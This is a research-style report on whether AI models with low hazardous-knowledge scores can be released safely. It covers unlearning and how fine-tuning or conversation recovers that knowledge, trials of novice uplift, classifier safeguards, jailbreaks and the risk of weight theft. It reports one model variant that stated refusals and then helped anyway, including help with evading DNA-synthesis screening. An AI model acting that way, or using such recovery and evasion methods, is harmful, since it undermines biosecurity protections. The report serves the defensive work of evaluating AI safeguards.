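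Most methods hardly affected Qwen3-32B, so there was little for an attack to recover. RMU left its biology score at 83.0%, slightly higher than before. The settings may explain this. Ataee and Triantafillou list a push of c = 6.5 for RMU, the value that Li and colleagues used for Zephyr-7B, but Li and colleagues needed 300 for Yi-34B, a model of about Qwen's size. The results also varied by model. RSV had no effect on the Llama models but cut Zephyr-7B's biology score to 27.9%, and the attack then reversed most of that effect. A developer therefore can't assume that a robustness result from someone else's model applies to their own.

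TRIAGE mainly aims to find out what unlearning changed inside a model without attacking it. Its central measure is how much unlearning shifts the sensitivity of the loss to each weight, on hazardous text and on ordinary text. Across the 11 attacked versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a larger shift on hazardous text tended to accompany more recovery (a rank correlation of 0.65). A large shift on ordinary text marked the broken models. With so few data points, the measure is better for deciding which models to attack first than for replacing the attack.

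### What users can bring back by talking to the model

Fine-tuning requires the ability to train the model. Pan and Wang instead tested how much knowledge comes back in ordinary conversation, using Llama 3 8B and Zephyr-7B. In their simplest test, the model answers a biology question and the user then asks it to reconsider, without saying whether the answer was right. The request gives no information about the correct answer, so a model without the knowledge should stay at about 25% accuracy. Llama's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 47.8% after unlearning with NPO, and from 25.0% to 41.5% after gradient ascent. Zephyr recovered much less under the same two methods, reaching 25.1% and 28.9%, respectively.

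In another test, the user tells the model that its first answer was wrong, and the model chooses from the other three options. A model that guesses gets a quarter of the questions right on the first attempt and a third of the rest on the second, for a total of 50%. Llama scored well above this, with 70.2% after NPO and 75.7% after gradient ascent. RMU models scored 53.8% and 55.8%, so the test recovered little knowledge from them.

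The NPO and gradient ascent models performed poorly, with the Llama versions scoring only 25% to 28% on MMLU. Few developers would release them, but they show that a model can appear badly damaged on a multiple-choice test and still reveal much of its hazardous knowledge when someone asks it to think again.

RMU held up better in conversation, but it responded oddly to example answers. Five solved biology questions in the prompt raised the NPO version of Llama from 25.3% to 35.2% but lowered the RMU version from 27.2% to 24.7%. The same examples also cut the RMU model's general MMLU score from 55.2% to 23.0%, whereas five sociology questions raised it to 61.1%. The hazardous text in the prompt probably triggers the scrambling, which leaves the model unable to answer anything that follows. A model that had never learned virology should not fail a history question because it had just read about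 a virus. A tester who adds hazardous examples should therefore also ask harmless questions after them, since a lower hazardous-knowledge score could otherwise be mistaken for especially thorough unlearning.

### What unlearning is still good for

Unlearning can still be useful. Deeb and Roger accept that removing information is more than safety strictly requires, and that making it hard to reach may be enough. Customers of a closed service can send prompts but normally can't alter the weights, and under those conditions the RMU model's score stayed close to chance in Pan and Wang's tests. Li and colleagues also tried an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that will get the model to answer. It got an answer from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the RMU version was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours on a data-centre graphics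 processor.

That experiment used only one question from each field, and skilled people have since extracted answers from RMU models with hand-written prompts. Even so, someone who tries a few questions out of curiosity or malice and then gives up will probably get nothing useful. Li and colleagues suggest giving vetted researchers access to the original model so that legitimate users don't lose help with virology and computer security. For published weights, they claim only that unlearning limits misuse of the model as downloaded.

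## Whether missing knowledge means little help to an attacker

Suppose a model scores near chance on WMDP's biology questions and short fine-tuning recovers nothing. The developer can then say with some confidence that the model doesn't know this material. A release decision usually needs a further claim, that the model can't give an attacker serious help. The argument for it runs:

1. A model can give serious help with a biological weapon only if it knows the kind of biology that WMDP tests.
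2. This model doesn't know it.
3. Therefore, this model can't give serious help.

Testing can support the claim that a model lacks hazardous knowledge, but the claim that such a model would give an attacker little help is harder to defend. A user might supply the missing facts in the prompt, or might need help that depends less on facts, such as working out why an experiment failed.

The reason for a low score also matters. A weak model that knows little virology is usually poor at reasoning and coding too, but a filtered or unlearned model may be good at both, so its low score is much weaker evidence that it can't help an attacker.

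### When the user supplies the facts

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use hazardous knowledge that someone else provided. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers, taken from the text that Li and colleagues had collected for unlearning. They told it to write questions that experts could answer from memory and that non-experts would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models saw only the question in the closed-book version and also saw the abstract in the open-book version.

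The filtered models did well once they had the abstract, as did the unfiltered one, but models with circuit breaking still tended to fail even though the abstract contained the answer, presumably because the abstract triggered the scrambling too. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstract, none of the defences worked, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

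O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model probably adds little in this situation, because a person who can search for the text can also read it. Their own questions fit this reply well, since they asked for questions that a non-expert with the abstract would find trivial.

Some experimental evidence also supports this. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. For one long virology problem, every participant received the key paper. The group with models scored 53.4% and the group without scored 58.2%, which Zhang and colleagues treat as no real difference. The comparison is flawed because the models sometimes refused and the participants' instructions were missing a section by mistake. Still, the result is roughly what one would expect if having the right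 paper accounts for much of how well novices do.

The reply fails when finding and reading a text isn't enough. An attacker may not know what to search for, or may find papers that disagree. They may understand a published method and still not see why their attempt failed. An agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as a search engine and act on the results over many steps, could do the searching and reading for them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, described below, novices in Zhang and colleagues' study averaged 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with both the internet and models, so being able to search did not make up for lacking a model on that test.

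Those were ordinary models with their biology knowledge intact, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap a filtered model with a search tool would have closed. A developer relying on data filtering would most want to see that comparison, and a trial could measure it directly.

### Testing practical help

WMDP mostly asks for facts. Several other tests come closer to what someone would ask in a laboratory.

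The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 279 questions on laboratory methods and on experiments that have gone wrong, 172 of which require the model to look at an image. It excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model has to select all the correct ones and no others. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about one time in 16 and a ten-statement question about one time in 1,000, so it would score close to zero overall, compared with 25% on WMDP. The test is also hard for experts, who scored 21.1% on the text-only questions according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) uses the same format for the pathogens that biosecurity experts worry about most.

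Other tests give models protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) that contain an error. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes ProtocolQA as using published protocols with a step changed or deleted. The model reads about the poor result and picks the correction from a list. An open-ended version removes the list, so the model has to find the fault itself. BioLP-bench also asks models to find a planted error without offering any options.

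A filtered model might do badly on some of these questions, since troubleshooting a virus culture is hard without knowing virology. But general laboratory biology, which filtering tries to preserve, may be enough to notice that a protocol has skipped a step. A developer therefore can't infer a low score on protocol errors from a low score on WMDP, and has to run both tests.

Doing well on questions about experiments may not predict success on longer tasks either. When Reflection AI compared its open model Beam with 12 others, Beam came first on HPCT, with about twice the experts' score, but eleventh on two tasks in which agents used software to design DNA sequences. These ranks are rough, because the top five models on HPCT were within a point of each other and each design task had only ten target sequences. Even so, the HPCT result alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about Beam's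 design ability.

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), by Lee, Worland and colleagues at the research institute RAND, reports a similar gap. Many of the seven models they tested scored around 80% when asked which specialised biology program performs a given function. All seven did worse when the question was part of a realistic scenario, and few could run the programs reliably. Data-handling mistakes caused many of the failed runs. Adding biological detail to the prompt did not reliably improve the results.

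If extra biology in the prompt often doesn't help an agent run such a program, removing biological knowledge may not hinder it much. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models already knew a good deal of biology without the additions.

Test builders are still moving towards everyday laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks on interpreting raw data from routine experiments. These data are often messier than the figures in published papers.

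### Trials with novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give a model to one group of people but not to another, and compare what the two groups achieve.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues did this in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that makes cells glow green. They had a goal for each task and a well-stocked laboratory, but no protocol.

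Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. Yet the models that participants could use included OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

Zhang and colleagues ran their study entirely on computers, and the results look very different. Of their 57 novices, ten had no science background and worked through question sets, alternating between having models and not having them. The other 47 had a science background and could program, and most did one long task, either with or without models. Some participants spent up to 13 hours on a problem. Across all tasks, models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The reported figure of 4.16 is an odds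 ratio.

The first two rows of the table come from the laboratory trial and the rest from the computer study.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three core laboratory tasks, all completed | 6.6% | 5.2% | – |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | – |
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Designing DNA fragments by computer | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
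| Long virology problem, key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they test different tasks. On a question set, a novice can gain a lot just by copying the model's answers, so the gain largely reflects the model's own score. In the laboratory, the novice has to turn the answers into working cells and DNA.

Novices didn't draw on all of the models' knowledge when answering the question sets. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%. One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. A few participants had found some of those questions online, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a model's own score as an upper limit on what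 a person can achieve with it.

### What the laboratory result leaves open

The laboratory trial leaves open whether models help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. After seeing the data, the team pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that models raise success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a slight hindrance and a substantial benefit.

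The forecasts were far from the trial's results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues report that forecasters expected 12% of people to finish without models and 27% with them. These well-informed people could see how well models did on question sets, and they expected uplift that the trial did not find.

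Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some techniques are easier to learn by watching.

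A later analysis points to the models' own mistakes. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the chat logs and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They looked at the task of joining DNA fragments, which began with choosing the right fragments from a list, a step that needs no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 participants with models as having requested the right fragments, and only 12 of them (21%) finished the task. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used both the right fragments and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%.

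The people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, in which case 41% is too high for the rest. Even so, both bad advice and a lack of practical skill held participants back. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written prompts. A developer releasing a model today therefore can't assume that its users would gain as little as the participants did in 2025.

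The analysis also partly supports the argument's first premise, because the models helped less where they lacked an ability the task required. But that ability was working with DNA sequences, which a test of facts such as WMDP doesn't measure well.

### Attack plans and expert-level answers

Amazon ran a much larger study that included planning as well as science. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in fictional scenarios. Some participants used a model from the start, some used only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help a day later. Experts who didn't know which plans involved a model then rated each plan for technical quality and for the chance that the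 attacker would succeed without being caught.

Gupta and colleagues set a demanding standard for "material uplift". On at least one measure, the model had to make a statistically significant difference of at least 10% of the scale for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards for that subject and reported that the model no longer crossed the threshold.

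The chemistry result is the most relevant to question scores. Experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 69% of cases, about the same as for radiological plans (68%), yet chemistry showed no material uplift. When participants revised their chemical plans, the experts saw some improvement in the operational side but none in the technical side. So expert-level answers don't reliably lead to better attack plans, and a model can improve a plan without improving its technical side.

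WMDP has no questions on radiological weapons. A developer who relied on WMDP alone would have had no information about the one area where Gupta and colleagues found material uplift.

The study relied on experts, who can only estimate whether a written plan would work. A result below the threshold may still involve some uplift, and with about 45 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

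Models change faster than anyone can run trials like these. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, published by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends regular trials, ideally every six months, to check whether benchmarks predict real effects. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate what would happen outside the laboratory.

### Cybersecurity

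None of these trials measured help with hacking, and their results shouldn't be applied to it. In hacking, the tools and the target are both software, so an agent can do the whole task itself, without needing a novice to carry out the steps.

An agent can also look up much of what WMDP's cybersecurity questions ask. To answer the question about LibFuzzer's "-max_len" setting, for example, an agent with LibFuzzer installed can print its list of settings. If a command fails, the error message often shows why, and the agent can try again within seconds. By contrast, a novice growing cells may wait days to find out that something went wrong and never learn what it was.

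A single answer is less informative when an attacker can easily try again. Reflection AI's DNA design task is easy to repeat because agents do it entirely in software. Beam succeeded in 82% of its completed attempts, but it solved all ten problems at least once when given three attempts at each. An attacker probing a computer system can often make far more than three attempts, although failed ones may attract attention.

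It is also hard to remove hacking knowledge without removing programming skill. Finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it both depend on skills that developers want their models to have. RMU cut one model's computer security score almost in half but left most of its college computer science score intact. A model like that may be unable to name certain attacks but still be able to develop one by writing and debugging code.

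The first premise of the argument is therefore weak for cybersecurity. A better test is to run the model as an agent against practice systems with known flaws, give it the usual tools and documentation, and count how often it breaks in over many attempts. If the model does well on this test, a low score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions is no reason to think it would be little help to an attacker.

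### When a low score rules out serious help

A high score doesn't prove uplift, as the laboratory trial showed with models that had beaten experts on paper. It is a reason to look more closely. A low score can rule out serious help, but only if four conditions hold:

- The missing knowledge is what the attacker lacks. A trained chemist may need no help with the chemistry and a lot with obtaining materials unnoticed.
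- The attacker can't supply it, or the model can't use it when they do. Filtering alone fails this condition whenever the relevant text is available and the model can do more with it than the attacker could.
- The model's remaining skills don't make up for the gap. It also has to do badly at troubleshooting, finding errors in protocols and running specialised software, with tools and several attempts allowed.
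- The knowledge stays missing under everything that users will be able to do to the model, which depends on how the developer releases it.

A small model that is bad at everything meets the first three fairly easily, but a capable model with one subject removed may meet none of them, even with the same WMDP score.

Developers can check much of this without waiting for a trial. They can give the same practical tests to versions of the model with and without the safeguard, both with access to a search tool and the relevant papers. If the two do about equally well, the safeguard has lowered the WMDP score without reducing the help that those tests measure. If the safeguarded version does much worse even with access to the papers, the developer can reasonably argue that the missing knowledge matters.

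## Releasing through a closed service

A low score can justify more if users cannot restore the missing knowledge. This is easiest to prevent when the developer keeps the weights private, because customers can then do little except send text and read the replies. The developer also sees that text and can change what the service will answer at any time.

### What the developer controls

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls around Claude Opus 4. Classifiers, which are themselves language models, check prompts and replies in real time and block a narrow range of content, at first only on biological weapons. Slower programs check conversations afterwards and are more accurate, but by then the user already has the reply. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks. When it learns of one, it has a language model write many variants and trains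 a classifier to recognise them, aiming to close the gap within days to weeks.

A developer can also act against a single customer, by suspending the account or limiting what it can access. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of questions from users flagged as potentially high risk. A developer can also change or withdraw the model for everyone. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic brought two models back in mid-2026 with a new classifier, which blocks the jailbreak that had led the US government to impose export controls in over 99% of cases. This would not have been possible if the weights had already been on other people's computers.

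Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop long exchanges that take someone through making a weapon, and doesn't intend them to withhold single, widely available facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. Because filters of this kind aren't aimed at the questions in WMDP, a model could score 85% on it through a public service whose filters work as planned.

### A low score as the second line of defence

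In a closed service, an attacker needs two things to go right. The request has to get past the safeguards, and the model has to know something useful. Roughly,

chance of useful help = chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the model can then help.

Suppose the safeguards stop 95% of hazardous requests and the model could help with 80% of them. Then 4% of hazardous requests get useful help. If the developer removes enough knowledge that the model could help with only 10%, the figure drops to 0.5%.

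These averages understate how much the missing knowledge lowers the risk, because safeguards don't fail at random. Developers worry most about a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic describes as one that extracts detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a field. Anyone who has one gets past the safeguards nearly every time. In the example, that person would get help with about 80% of requests from the first model and about 10% from the second, until the developer notices and repairs the filter.

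The benefit is smaller when an attacker who gets past the filters can supply the missing facts in the prompt. But if customers can't fine-tune the model, the developer doesn't have to show that the knowledge would stay missing after fine-tuning.

### Capability and exposure

Readers often confuse two kinds of test. A capability test measures what the model can do with its safeguards off and with good elicitation, so it supports claims about the worst that could happen if every protection failed. An exposure test measures what a customer can get from the service as sold, so it supports claims about the product on the day of the test.

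The UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's models against a simulated company network with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. In the summary of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it warns that the results don't reflect performance in public deployment. Developers are probably more tempted to make the opposite mistake and treat a filtered service's refusals as evidence that the model knows little.

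Many tests are run with some safeguards on and others off. In April 2026 SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risk, evaluated a version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's outer filters off but the model's own refusals in place. The model refused fewer hazardous prompts than GPT-5.4 had with its filters on. SecureBio could not draw a clear conclusion about refusals in deployment from this, because the two models were tested under different conditions.

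The cleanest capability test uses a model with no outer filters and no trained refusals, which SecureBio calls "railfree". Testers who lack such a model often report a refusal-corrected score, which is the model's accuracy on only the questions it answered. That score can mislead when refusals are common. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions in HPCT, the test on high-risk pathogens, so its corrected score rests on less than a tenth of them, and those may not be typical.

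A model can also state a refusal and still help. On one protein-design task, the GPT-5.5 version made a refusal statement in every run, then often researched an "alternative" that met many of the original task's criteria. Counting those runs as refusals overstates the protection, and a refusal-corrected score excludes them. Detecting this kind of help requires someone to read at least a sample of the replies.

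### GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its safeguards

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) shows why a developer needs both kinds of test. OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of the model on 26 October, about three weeks before the public release. The variants had the same weights but different safeguards.

The model's first variant with the biological classifiers off scored about 61% on the VCT, a test of practical virology, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. An inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it can't give dangerous help, would probably have failed.

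Advanced Screening Evasion was the more revealing test. It measures whether an AI agent can get past the software that DNA synthesis companies use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. The railfree variant scored 69.8%. The table shows how often each variant refused to try.

| Variant | Outer classifiers | Model's own refusals | Requests refused | Claim the result bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
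| Railfree | Off | Removed | 0% | What the model can do |
| First variant with classifiers off | Off | On | 2.1% | What remains if the classifiers fail |
| Updated variant with classifiers off | Off | On, after a correction | 100% | The same, after the correction |
| Three production configurations | On | On | 100% | What a customer gets by asking directly |

Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request on this test even with the classifiers off, but the first variant almost always went ahead with them. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped with ways to evade the screening, which a user could have tried on the original sequence.

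SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated configurations on 6 November. Being able to make repairs this quickly is an advantage of closed release. But SecureBio checked the correction on the same test that had exposed the problem, so the perfect result is weaker evidence about other dangerous tasks. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals of high-risk requests after seeing its resistance to jailbreaks get worse. It is unclear whether this was the same correction.

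A tester with access only to the production service would have missed all this. The production variants refused every request because classifiers blocked it, however the model itself would have responded. SecureBio points out that attackers may get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, and that developers switch them off for some trusted customers. With the first variant, either would have given the user almost unrestricted access to a capable model.

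The knowledge score can't show whether any safeguard works. When SecureBio plotted four variants on the VCT, their refusal-corrected scores were all between about 59% and 62%, as one would expect from models with the same weights.

### Refusal rates change after launch

SecureBio also runs a test of refusals called *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026). It has 398 hazardous prompts that a model should refuse for ordinary users and 144 harmless ones that it should answer, some of them deliberately borderline. The testers send each prompt to a model ten times, each time as a single message with no jailbreak attempt. They count a reply as an answer if it provides the requested content, even if that content is wrong. BioTIER is therefore an exposure test for direct requests.

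Marshall and colleagues ran the prompts on 52 models, then repeated the test on four of them in July 2026. The first four rows of the table show the results. The last two rows come from SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which describes regular runs in October and November.

| Model | Interval | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
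| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% → 73.5% | Change of about 2 points at most |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% → 52.3% | Change of about 2 points at most |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% → 68.0% | Change of about 2 points at most |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% → 95.0% | Change of about 2 points at most |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5% → about 80% | Slight rise, to near 99% |
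| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | About 99% both times | 37.3% → 56.7% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the large shifts, because with 398 prompts the 95% margin of error on a score is at most about 5 points, and comparing results on the same prompts should narrow it further. The type of refusal also changed. None of Gemini's refusals in May came from a filter outside the model, but almost all of them did in July. Google had probably added or tightened a filter, possibly without changing the model's weights.

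Developers have good reasons to make such changes, since a strict filter blocks legitimate research. Claude Opus 5.5 was turning away most of the harmless prompts in late October. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring dual-use work such as virology. Even a sensible change means that a refusal rate measured before it no longer applies to the service.

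An exposure figure therefore needs a date, and someone needs to repeat the test. A capability figure lasts longer because it stays roughly valid until the weights change, although better elicitation may raise it.

A high average refusal rate can also hide a weakness on one theme. The four models that refused the most hazardous prompts still answered up to 83% of those on one high-risk theme, which Marshall and colleagues keep anonymous. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. A lack of knowledge could be especially useful here, because a model that doesn't know the answer can't give it, even when every safeguard has failed to recognise the request as dangerous. The developer would still have to think of the theme when choosing which documents to remove.

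### From inability to safeguards

Until early 2025, leading developers mostly relied on inability arguments. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 under its ordinary protections because it judged the model far enough below its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches that threshold if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, making or using such a weapon.

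Claude Opus 4 came three months later and did clearly better on Anthropic's tests. Some outside experts who tested it said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard", its name for the stronger protections. It applied them as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold.

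That decision follows from Anthropic's policy, which required the stronger protections both for models that reach a threshold and for models that Anthropic hadn't yet shown to be sufficiently far below one. Uncertainty therefore counts against an inability argument. As scores rise, the uncertainty becomes harder to remove, because a high score doesn't prove that a model would help an attacker, and a trial that could settle the matter takes months. OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having high biological capability although it had no definitive evidence that the model could give meaningful help.

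Both companies had moved to a safeguards argument, in which they accept that a model may be capable and claim that its protections stop misuse. By 2026 they were conceding much more capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company's model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. The case for release then has to rest on access controls, filters and attempts to break them.

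A hazardous-knowledge score matters less in this kind of case. If the score is high, the developer has to show that the safeguards can contain a capable model. A low score can support the case as a second line of defence, but the release doesn't depend on it. If the low score is wrong but the exposure tests are good, the developer has lost a margin of safety, which is a smaller error than releasing a dangerous model with no protection.

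### When a closed release has the open-weight problem

All of this assumes that users can reach the weights only through the developer's service. Three things can break that assumption.

Many developers let customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own data. Anthropic warns that its tests of safeguards may be "difficult or impossible" to pass if untrusted users can fine-tune the model without moderation, and it mentions releasing the weights in the same sentence. A small fine-tuning job might be enough to undo unlearning, as Ataee and Triantafillou's attack showed.

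The developer can screen what customers upload, but a screen for hazardous biology may miss data that restores the knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting*, cybersecurity text was enough to bring back biology knowledge. It is safer to assume that fine-tuning can remove both the model's refusals and the effect of unlearning, and to keep the outer classifiers running on every customized model. Unlike with published weights, the developer still has the logs and can shut the model down. If the case for release relies on a low score, the developer should measure that score after the strongest fine-tuning available to customers.

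**Theft.** A thief with the weights can run the model on other computers, with no filter or monitoring and for as long as they like. Anthropic lists more than 100 new controls against this. An employee who needs the weights has to get a second person's approval, for example, and access expires automatically. Another control limits how fast data can leave the secure systems. If a model took up one terabyte and a thief could copy out 10 gigabytes a day without being noticed, the theft would take 100 days. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

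Anthropic doesn't claim that its security standard will stop state-sponsored groups that target the company specifically, or employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the model's weights. These groups include some of the people best placed to steal a model. How much a reviewer should rely on a low score depends partly on how likely they think a theft is, and on whether the thief could restore the knowledge.

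A developer might publish the weights of an old model after replacing it. The original tests of the service would no longer apply, because the filters and monitoring don't come with the download. The developer would have to assess the release from the beginning, and might find that it was now relying mainly on a low score that had previously been a useful extra.

### Giving sensitive material only to verified users

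Some researchers have good reason to ask about dangerous viruses, and developers usually serve them by lifting restrictions on a model that already has the knowledge. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for life-science research, also lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards in its table of contents.

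The weakness of this design is that every copy of the model, including the public one, holds the hazardous knowledge. A developer could instead leave the most sensitive documents out of training and supply them only to verified users, through a search tool or directly in the prompt. Filtered models can use text supplied this way, but models with circuit breaking tend to fail on it.

Marshall and colleagues come close to proposing this. They would keep a very narrow set of the most dangerous topics out of training data and have models refuse general users' questions about them. They would give verified scientists access to a broader set of dual-use topics, such as methods of engineering viruses, through models with controlled access. They don't specify whether those models should learn the material in training or look it up. If the models looked it up, one filtered model could serve both groups.

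The gain would be greatest when security fails. A jailbreak of the public service would reach a model that was never trained on the documents. A stolen customer password would expose the library until the developer closed the account, but someone who stole the weights wouldn't get the knowledge with them.

This approach also has drawbacks. A virologist may get worse help from a model that sees the field's papers only when they are supplied to it than from one trained on thousands of them. Many sensitive papers are public, so an ordinary user could paste one into the public service. That service would need an input filter to catch this, though a whole paper gives a classifier far more to recognise than a short question does. For unpublished material, the library would need protection. Limits on outgoing data would help little because a collection of documents is tiny compared with a model's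 weights.

A developer considering this design could test it with fairly little effort by giving verified scientists' questions to a filtered model with the library and to an unfiltered model without restrictions. For the public release, the relevant hazardous-knowledge score is that of the filtered model without the library. The verified users' version is a different service, so its score would not describe the public one.

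## Publishing the weights: what it costs to recover the knowledge

Once the weights are public, any protection has to lie in the weights themselves. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which tests another safeguard on WMDP, describes closed serving as the setting WMDP assumes, and excludes attackers who have the weights. For an open release, a low score describes only the model as downloaded. The release decision depends more on the recovery cost, meaning the resources an attacker needs to undo the safeguard.

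### The test an open-weight release needs

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. A developer can at most hope to make this too much work for the people they worry about. A useful test therefore begins by describing those people's budget, training text and skills.

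The weakest attacker removes the model's refusals but adds no knowledge. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open family of models, describes a test of this kind. Testers questioned the release candidates and "abliterated" copies, which had lost their refusals, and got no useful dual-use information from either in the cases they analysed. That is reassuring about someone who downloads a modified copy and asks it questions, but it is little evidence of what someone could do by training the model on virology papers, and even less of what someone could do with a curated library of them and a few thousand dollars.

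The tester then fine-tunes the model as each attacker might, trying several settings because a single failed attempt proves little. An attacker would keep the best run, so the tester reports that one. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) likewise choose, for every model they attack, the learning rate that restores the lost ability in the fewest steps.

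The test also needs an unfiltered model for comparison, trained in the same way on the same text but without the filter. Suppose a filtered model scores 45% after an attack. If the unfiltered model also scores 45%, the attacker has recovered everything. If the unfiltered model scores 70%, the attacker has recovered less than half of its margin above chance. Training filtered and unfiltered pairs at smaller sizes takes less compute than training a full-sized unfiltered model, although small models may not behave like large ones.

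The result should be a curve of the score against the resources used to recover the knowledge, and it should report the amount of text, the computing time and the number of failed attempts. Saying that a model "resists 10,000 steps" of training is not enough, because the amount of text processed in each step can vary widely. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as competing measures, and researchers haven't settled on one.

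### Two filters and an unfiltered twin

O'Brien and colleagues came close to running this test. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion contained a larger share of scientific papers and of questions with answers. The filtered models had the same design and settings as the unfiltered one and were trained on the same amount of text, so the filter is the only plausible cause of a large difference between them.

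To build the filters, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from the papers that Li and colleagues had released with WMDP for unlearning. They kept 6,178 of these terms and treated any document containing two or more as suspect. The strong filter discarded every suspect document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it used a small classifier to recheck suspect documents and discarded only 5.0% of that stage's documents.

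The word list caught 98% of the target documents in testing, but in the broader of two test sets, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Filtering still did little damage to general ability. Averaged over four general tests, the unfiltered model scored 56.1%, the model trained with the strong filter scored 55.5%, and the one trained with the weak filter scored 57.9%. Even the most elaborate version of the filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

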